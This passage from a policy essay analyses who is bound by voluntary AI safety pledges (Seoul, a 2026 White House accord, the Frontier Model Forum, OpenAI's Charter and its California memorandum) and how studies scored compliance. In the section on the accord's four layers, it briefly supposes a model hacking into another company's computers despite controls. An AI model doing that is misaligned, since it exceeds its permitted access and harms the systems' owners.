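In a separate paragraph of the Seoul text, the organizations also affirm a list of "current best practices" that is nearly the same as the eight American commitments, from red-teaming to research on society's greatest challenges. The American commitments may have lapsed under their expiry clause, but the Seoul paragraph does not expire when regulation arrives. If Microsoft, for example, decided that California's law had ended its 2023 commitments, it would still have affirmed most of them in Seoul. Companies that never joined the American pledge,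 such as Naver and Mistral AI, also affirmed the Seoul list.

Paragraph VI comes closest to dealing with individual people. It says organizations are to keep the commitments in paragraphs I to V, including by reviewing their internal governance and "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". A company that makes nobody responsible for checking a model against the thresholds would therefore be in breach, even if all its models turned out to be safe. This partly addresses Thompson's problem of many hands.

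The paragraph does not specify who should hold these roles or how senior they should be. A company could give the job to its board, a vice-president or a junior analyst who has no power to delay a release. It has no deadline for replacing someone who leaves, and the person it appoints owes the duty to the company, not to the public. Under paragraph VII, organizations should be open about how they carry out paragraph VI, so an outsider can reasonably ask a company who decides whether a model is too dangerous. The exception for risky or commercially sensitive details still applies, but a job title seems unlikely to be either.

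### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of September 2026 followed calls from several AI executives to slow development of the most advanced models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest concern to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the hack. Company leaders met President Trump at the White House on 29 September, and he published the accord the same day.

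The accord has two names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. An ANI report published by webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

"Joint commitment" is also Gilbert's term, but the passages that ANI quotes are mostly distributive. "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each must put its own controls in place. If OpenAI failed to find an auditor, Google would not be in breach. The exception is an agreement to meet regularly and update safety standards as models improve, which no company can do alone. If the meetings didn't happen, the group would have failed, and it might be impossible to say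 which member was at fault. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", but the document commits them to little joint action beyond these meetings and updates.

#### Who signed

According to ANI, Trump and six technology leaders personally signed the document: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). ANI calls all six chief executives, although OpenAI's chief executive is Sam Altman, not Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which took part in the pledges of July 2023 and May 2024, are not on the list.

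News reports differ on who signed. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the executives as the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the signatories as Trump and "six AI firms", and Duball and the AI Safety Newsletter also have the companies signing. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can only sign through a person. The important question is whether the six people also made a promise on their own behalf.

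The wording suggests that the signers committed their companies and not themselves. In the last sentence quoted from the document, they say what "we believe" and then that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The promised actions also make sense only for companies, since they involve a board of directors and an auditor to examine models, and Zuckerberg personally has neither a board nor models to audit. The natural reading is that if he left Meta, the company would still be bound and he would not.

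An executive's personal signature still makes it hard for a company to claim later that a junior employee agreed without permission, a possible excuse for some of the names on the Seoul list. It also makes it easier to embarrass a particular person. But this is a matter of reputation and doesn't bind the executive to the pledge.

Trump's signature is harder to interpret. He does not run a company that trains frontier models, so "our companies" does not include him, and none of the quoted passages commits the government to anything. He might have signed as a witness, as the host, or to receive the promise. If he received the promise, it is unclear whether he did so personally or on behalf of the United States, and therefore whether his successor could complain about a breach.

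By December it was also somewhat unclear whether xAI or SpaceX was the party to the accord. The September reports name xAI, but when the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed SpaceX instead. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI. If only xAI is bound, SpaceX could move the training of its models to another subsidiary without breaking the accord. If SpaceX took on the commitment by agreeing to the deadlines, such a move would not release it from the commitment. The second reading is more plausible after December, but it depends on what SpaceX did later, not on the accord's wording.

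#### The four layers and the board

The accord divides each company's duties into four layers. First, the company must have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and oversees the whole arrangement.

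In the passage about hacking, the company promises only to have controls meant to stop its models from hacking. If a model breaks into another company's computers anyway, that is evidence of poor controls, but it does not by itself prove that the company broke its promise. The company could answer that its controls were robust and that no controls are perfect.

The board committee is the most significant addition to the earlier pledges. The Seoul text requires roles but lets a company put them anywhere, while the accord names a specific body whose members the public can usually look up. The accord also separates the people who run the controls from those who judge them, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a failure from the directors.

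It also raises a problem of authority. Boards normally set up their own committees, so the six chief executives promised something that their boards had to deliver. A board that creates the committee has in effect adopted the promise. If a board refused, the company might say that its chief executive had exceeded their authority, but outsiders would have good reason to think that a chief executive who signs a document beside the president has cleared it with the directors.

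The board requirement also bears on whether affiliates are bound. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary, and the board with well-known independent directors is that of its parent, Alphabet. A committee of that board could oversee Google's models, but Alphabet would then be carrying out a promise it is not named as making. The same reasoning applies to xAI and SpaceX. Nothing in the quoted text extends the accord to parent companies, but Google and xAI may be unable to keep the fourth promise without their parents' help.

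"Independent" also needs a definition. Directors usually count as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. A committee of directors he can replace is independent of Meta's management in the usual sense, but perhaps not in the sense a worried reader has in mind.

The September document set no deadlines. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, and the White House published them on X. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the commitments remain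 voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates make the accord easier to check than its predecessors. On 1 January 2027, Meta will either have hired an auditor or not, though it will be much harder to establish whether the auditor is any good. "Aim to hold" is weaker than the other phrases, because a company that tried and failed to arrange the meeting would have kept its promise.

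#### "Morally binding"

Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump said the authorities would catch people who misuse AI, and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

People call an agreement morally binding partly to indicate that it isn't legally binding. English courts, for instance, have refused to enforce business agreements whose parties stated that they were bound in honour only. An American court would look at the whole document, and a remark by the president to reporters might carry less weight than a clause in the text. Still, it would be awkward to argue that the six companies thought they were making a contract when one of the signatories had publicly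 called the agreement morally binding.

The phrase also doesn't specify to whom the companies are morally bound. On Gilbert's account, Amodei could complain if Google hired no auditor, because both are parties. According to the document, the four layers are also supposed to give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, so customers and the public are intended beneficiaries. That gives them a stronger moral complaint than they would have if the companies had made the agreement only for their own convenience. But a beneficiary is not necessarily a promisee, and the accord provides no way for either group to bring a complaint.

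The accord differs from the 2023 commitments in how long it lasts. It says that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time", but that the companies are committed "regardless of whether this is required". A new statute would therefore not end the pledge. The quoted passages contain no end date or procedure for withdrawing. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as "a start", which suggests that the companies expect to add to it but does not show how long the existing promises will last.

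### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also act through a standing organization. In the second of the 2023 commitments, each company agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

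A company can satisfy most of this commitment by joining a forum. The text describes a body through which companies "can develop, advance, and adopt" standards, but "can" doesn't require them to do so, so a company that attends every meeting and adopts none of the standards has arguably done what it promised.

Membership in the Forum by itself commits a company to little more than supporting the Forum's work. According to the founding announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, for instance by taking part in joint projects. These are conditions for admission. A company that released a dangerous model might no longer meet them, but the terms include no promise not to release one.

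Members can take on further duties by separate agreement. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The promisees are fairly clearly the other members, so if one company hid a serious vulnerability, the rest could complain that it had broken its word to them. The public is not a party to the agreement, though it might suffer most from the vulnerability.

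The Forum also does not make promises on its members' behalf. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, welcomed the Seoul commitments and looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice", but the Forum is not a signatory. Its members agreed individually, which avoids the question of whether a trade association had authority to commit them. It also means that nobody can hold the Forum responsible if a member breaks the pledge.

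### The wordings compared

The table uses the July version of the 2023 commitments and the Forum's founding terms, except where it refers to the agreement of 2025.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Companies making this commitment" | "Organisations" | Each company | Member companies |
| Signatory | Seven companies, not named in the text | Sixteen named organizations, with more added later | Six executives for their companies, and the president | Four founding companies; others joined later |
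| Affiliates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; Google DeepMind appears only in the press release | No clause reported, but the board committee may require a parent's help | Not mentioned |
| Staff | Not bound; the company limits their access to model weights | Not bound; the company assigns them roles | Not bound; an internal team checks the controls | Not mentioned |
| Contractors | Not bound; outside experts help with red-teaming | Not bound; outside evaluators may assess models | Not bound by the accord; an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Not mentioned |
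| Successors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No clause reported; SpaceX appears in place of xAI in December | Not mentioned |
| Promisee | None named; the introduction asserts a duty to the public | None named; two governments "secured" the commitment | None named; customers and the public are meant to benefit | The other members, under the 2025 agreement on sharing information |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date; approaches may change if the organization explains why | No end date reported; continues whether or not a law requires the same steps | No fixed term |

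## What studies scoring companies against their pledges found

The Biden White House published its 2023 commitments without setting up any way to check them. Two years later, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford carried out the first thorough check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

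### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a phrase from the text. The seventh commitment, on risks to society, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgments. The researchers accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count. Two of the four researchers separately scored every indicator, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed.

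The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

These gaps do not show that joining early, or joining the Forum, made a company more careful. The researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first seven companies already did. Some points came from membership itself. All sixteen companies received the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Amazon, Anthropic and Google received another point, for sharing information with other companies, because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. This point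 is evidence of what the Forum does, but it does not show what Amazon told the other members.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and uncertainty about how the commitments applied to each company. The companies' documents also varied in detail. A company accused of breaking one of these commitments could fairly reply that neutral readers disagree about what it promised.

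The companies also interpreted the pledges in their own ways. Meta claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

A large company can also keep a promise in one part of its business and work against it in another. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit helpful steps and ignore contradictory ones. A stricter scorer who held Meta as a whole to the pledge could have withheld the point.

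### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so it doesn't prove a breach. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company could fulfill most of the others without publishing anything and score zero on them.

This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on it: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues accept that a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But they point out that for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

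A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its pledge. Inflection scored zero, but in January 2025, about two weeks after the study's cut-off date, it answered an inquiry from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, by saying that it encrypts its model weights and that only authorized staff, who undergo additional background checks, can handle them. The Brennan Center published this answer in a collection of company emails that opens with one from Amazon, Schrantz (2025). If the answer is true, Inflection may well have been keeping part of its promise when it scored zero, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

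The study is inconsistent about Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software. The text lists it among the eleven zeros and gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while the charts give it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Palantir told the Brennan Center that it had "limited exposure" on this point because developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, is not a core part of its business. Either score is defensible, because a company with no secret weights can't fail to protect them or show that it has protected any.

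### Promises that do not fit every signatory

The companies did best on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But half of the sixteen made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. This is logical, since a company that makes no images cannot break a promise to label them, but it means the average overstates what the companies did. Inflection scored 100%, though it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 84%, and one of them, Apple, scored zero.

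Palantir went further and said that most of the White House commitments were written for developers of foundation models. It said it had concentrated on "executing on the spirit of these commitments" by helping customers use AI responsibly. Palantir had still made all eight commitments, but a promise about activities a company does not carry out commits it to almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing commitments either for named companies or for one layer of the supply chain, such as companies that train models or companies that build products with them. The White House did something similar in 2024, when it secured commitments against image-based sexual abuse that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Writing commitments this way would clarify which promises apply to Microsoft, but not whether those promises also cover its subsidiary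 LinkedIn.

The researchers also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that it had been kept, and they suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge. They praise Anthropic for a web page that listed the actions it had taken on each of its commitments. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company has kept its word.

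### Who published a safety framework

A promise to publish something is much easier to check. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. If nobody can find a company's framework, the company has almost certainly broken that promise, because a document the public can't find is not really published.

In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. The Seoul commitments had twenty signatories by then. Ten of the twelve companies were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The original signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unless these six published something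 that METR does not count as a framework, an outsider can tell that they are in breach without seeing any internal documents.

Even this count depends on an assumption about who is bound. The company on the Seoul list is Google, but METR attributes the framework to Google DeepMind. Crediting Google with the framework assumes that its AI laboratory can keep a promise on its behalf. That seems reasonable, but then Google should also answer for the laboratory's failures.

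Companies can also publish a framework without promising to halt development or deployment. The Seoul pledge covers both, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR did not record how easily a company could get around these conditions.

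### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgment. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

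| Company | Overall grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

These grades reflect reviewers' opinions of how safely a company behaves, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade, but it had made no promises in Seoul to break. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they face more binding rules. Mistral and Z.ai did promise a framework but had still not published one.

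#### Weakened promises to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. METR counted all four among the six companies whose frameworks had both halting conditions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

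According to the reviewers, Anthropic's new wording replaces its promise of a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's new wording lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Like the ten labs' "if the others do" promise, this wording would let companies relax their safeguards together without clearly breaking their pledges.

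The same problem affects the companies' more recent calls for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. But none of the three promised to slow or pause first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that each call depends on several companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

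The Index can show that a company weakened a promise, but not whether the Seoul text's clause on change allowed it to do so.

#### Who can stop a release

The reviewers also asked who inside each company could stop a dangerous release. They credited Anthropic with having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases and that xAI's gives nobody clear authority to decide.

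Public documents can show whether a company has given someone the job, as the Seoul text requires, but they rarely show what that person did. If OpenAI released a model against its advisory group's advice, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company or a whistleblower told them. The Index's scores therefore cannot solve Thompson's problem of many hands.

The grades also combine the conduct of different parties. In judging Google DeepMind, reviewers criticized a gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political behavior. In judging xAI, they contrasted Elon Musk's personal support for a California safety bill with the company's silence on most policy questions. Combining parties makes sense for readers deciding whether to trust a group of companies and its leaders. It is less useful for deciding who broke a promise, because a laboratory doesn't control its parent's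 lobbying, and Musk's personal support for a bill doesn't commit xAI.

The institute acknowledges that it can't check individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

### Who answered the Brennan Center, and for whom

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. They made eight commitments to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections, including one to be transparent with the public. The accord did not require them to report what they did, but they had three chances to report voluntarily: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center in December 2024.

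The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and took the companies' claims at face value. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities to report, the companies' reports covered an average of 66% of the commitments.

The Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rated a commitment "not met" when a company did not report on it. About two thirds of these ratings went to companies that sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports left out a commitment. Anthropic's letter to Warner, for example, covered seven of the eight commitments but not educating the public, so Anthropic received "not met" for that one.

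The people who answered the Brennan Center's emails about their companies' pledges included a senior director of corporate communications at Arm, LG AI Research's principal policy officer, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, a director of information integrity at Microsoft, and a director of privacy and civil liberties at Palantir. This is partly because the Brennan Center sent several of its requests to press offices. These people probably have authority to describe what their companies have done, but their emails do not show who was responsible for doing it.

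Microsoft answered for itself and for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, which had each signed the accord separately. The Brennan Center credited LinkedIn and GitHub only with actions that Microsoft attributed to them by name. This seems right, because Microsoft can report on its subsidiaries' behalf, but its work elsewhere doesn't fulfill the pledges they made themselves.

One signatory, TrueMedia, which ran a tool for detecting fake images and video, closed on 14 January 2025, two days before answers were due. The Brennan Center rated all eight commitments "not applicable" for that request. The rating is fair, but it means a signatory can drop out of the record without anyone deciding whether it kept its promises.

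### Whether the 2023 promises survived the change of president

President Biden left office on 20 January 2025, and his successor revoked his executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. It also did not trigger the commitments' expiry clause, which requires regulation.

The Brennan Center's request is the best test of whether the companies agreed, though the Center asked about their progress, not their plans under Trump. Six of the answers discussed the White House commitments. Amazon came closest to saying it would keep them. On 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, Schrantz wrote on its behalf that "we continue to invest in AI safety and security in line with those commitments". On 21 January, Stability AI listed its progress under the commitments.

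The other four answered in the last days of the Biden administration. Palantir wrote that its focus "has been – and remains" on providing tools for responsible AI. Google described work it had "continued to build on", while OpenAI and Inflection went through the commitments one by one. None of the six mentioned the change of president or promised to keep the commitments for any particular period.

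Microsoft was asked about both pledges, but on 22 January it answered only about the elections accord. A promise stays in force whether or not the company repeats it, so this omission isn't evidence that Microsoft had abandoned the White House commitments.

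## Company cases: parents, subsidiaries, successors and changed policies

Several AI developers have been taken over, lost many of their staff at once or restructured since making their pledges. Unlike the arrival of a new president, these events change the companies that made the pledges. Other developers kept the same structure but rewrote their pledges.

### DeepMind and Google

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014. According to press accounts, DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military or surveillance purposes and that Google set up an ethics board. Neither company has published the agreement, and Google never revealed who sat on the board.

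If these accounts are right, Google made the promise to DeepMind's founders. The founders could complain if Google broke it, but they could also release Google from it. Employees who later joined DeepMind because of the promise could do neither, and they had no text of it to check.

Google made its second promise publicly in June 2018, when it published its AI Principles after thousands of its employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge covered all of Google, including its cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI tools. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces in other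 areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed an internal letter about Google's reported cloud contracts with military organizations. They were particularly worried about Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to find out whether armies and weapons makers were Google Cloud customers and, if so, to cut off their access to DeepMind's technology.

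Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, reportedly answered at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to obey its terms of service. On this account, DeepMind is responsible for what it builds, while customers are responsible to Google for how they use it. That is much narrower than the 2014 condition, which was supposed to apply to DeepMind's technology wherever it was used. Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023 had also made it hard to say what that technology was.

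DeepMind's promise about its own work did not bind Google Cloud, since a subsidiary can't direct its owner. Google's own promises did bind its cloud business, but the first was secret and the second allowed most military contracts. An outsider would have needed the contracts to prove a breach, and Google does not publish them.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In its announcement, Google cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. The new principles mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but they do not rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He is one of the founders who reportedly obtained the 2014 condition, the private counterpart of the list, and was therefore among the few people entitled to complain if Google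 broke it.

### Inflection AI and xAI

Another DeepMind founder, Mustafa Suleyman, later co-founded Inflection AI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection was on the Seoul list two months later.

The UK government's press release quotes Reid Hoffman, an Inflection co-founder who had not moved to Microsoft, although he sat on its board. Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the next summit, in France. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes none from Inflection.

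The Seoul promise stayed with Inflection, which was still a legal entity with its own name and managers. Inflection made that promise after the team had left, so the departed engineers had no part in it. The White House commitments are a better test of whether a promise stays with the company when people leave, because Inflection made them in 2023, when Suleyman was chief executive. In its January 2025 answer to the Brennan Center, the company did not suggest that those commitments had left with him.

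In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the accompanying licence, amounted to a merger under competition law, though it raised no objection. By that reasoning, Microsoft took over much of Inflection's business and might count as its successor, but no rule extends the reasoning to voluntary pledges.

The question mattered little in practice because Microsoft had made both pledges itself. If the team had joined a company with no pledges, it could have built a forbidden model there without anyone breaking a pledge. Inflection, which had turned to AI tools for businesses, could easily have kept its promise not to build one.

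Inflection itself broke its promise to publish a framework, and the evidence is public. Either of the governments that announced the pledge could complain, but nothing appears to have happened to the company, perhaps because it no longer seemed dangerous enough to pursue.

xAI changed owners, but its people stayed with the company. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024, merged with his social network X in March 2025, and became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and published the framework in August 2025.

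A change of owner does not cancel a company's promises. But SpaceX, which is not on the original Seoul list and did not make the promise itself, gained control over whether xAI keeps it. If SpaceX trained a dangerous model with its own staff, both companies could deny being in breach. If SpaceX absorbed xAI completely, it would be xAI's successor and would struggle to explain why it had inherited the models without the pledge.

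In December, SpaceX agreed to deadlines under the White House accord, but this does not settle the matter, because the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all is a separate commitment.

### OpenAI's Charter and its computing promise

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a single nonprofit organization. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

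The OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival would demand a lot of OpenAI, but it is very hard to break because OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and how close it is to building AGI. The details are left to case-by-case agreements. A rival that thought it qualified could ask for help, but the Charter gives it no way to compel OpenAI to provide it.

The meaning of "we" has also become less clear. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it converted this business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The nonprofit that made the promise in 2018, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that would have to stop competing but no longer runs it.

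OpenAI made a more concrete promise in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Journalists reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it.

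OpenAI clearly made this pledge, but it is hard to measure whether the company kept it. "Secured to date" covers only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of what it used, and the four years do not end until mid-2027. OpenAI could have given the team very little compute in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. It could also say that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted towards the pledge. OpenAI has not published an account that would let anyone check.

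The researchers who joined the team because of the promise had the best grounds for complaint, but in practice they resigned. They had relied on the promise when they took the job, much as the granddaughter in *Ricketts v. Scothorn* relied on a promissory note when she quit her job.

### The memorandum with California

The 2025 restructuring produced a much more precise document, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. OpenAI had built up its assets under a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The memorandum sets out what California got in return. Delaware issued its own statement of no objection, whose terms give its attorney general advance notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*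 (2025).

The California document has two parties: Attorney General Rob Bonta, on behalf of the people of the state, and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. It defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries are not parties. Renny Hwang signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc." as deputy general counsel of a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Each signer confirms in one clause that they have authority to bind the party they represent.

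Many of the duties fall on the public benefit corporation, which is not a party. It is to publish a progress report at least once a year, and its senior members are to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. If it published no report, the state's complaint would be against the nonprofit, which has in effect promised that its subsidiary will perform these duties. The nonprofit therefore can't defend itself, as the parent in *Bestfoods* could, by pointing out that its subsidiary is a separate company.

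The safety provisions let the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, require safeguards and halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety decisions, and the attorney general receives a copy. The contract resembles a flow-down clause, except that it runs from a parent to its subsidiary. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

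The nonprofit must also give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice requirement does not give a state the power to veto the plan, so a state that objected would need other legal grounds to stop it.

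Unlike any of the pledges discussed so far, the agreement cannot be ended by one side alone, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It specifies who would be in breach and who may complain, and it gives the complainant regular evidence, but it sets no penalties. Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, though a finished restructuring would be very difficult to undo.

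The memorandum does little to bind OpenAI to its older promises. It doesn't mention the 20% of computing power. It requires the corporation to publish the Charter, and adds that the Charter describes principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". Bonta could argue that this includes the promise to stop competing. OpenAI could answer that it agreed to publish a document and has done so. The memorandum refers to the Charter as it stands on OpenAI's website, and doesn't require notice of changes to it.

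#### What critics said after a year

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, predicted that the restructuring's implementation might matter more than its legal terms. The coalition's *November Update*, written soon after the deal, listed five indicators to watch over the following year.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company around the first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its main complaint is that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board, so mostly the same people supervise the business and run it. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to such a seat on 9 September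 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

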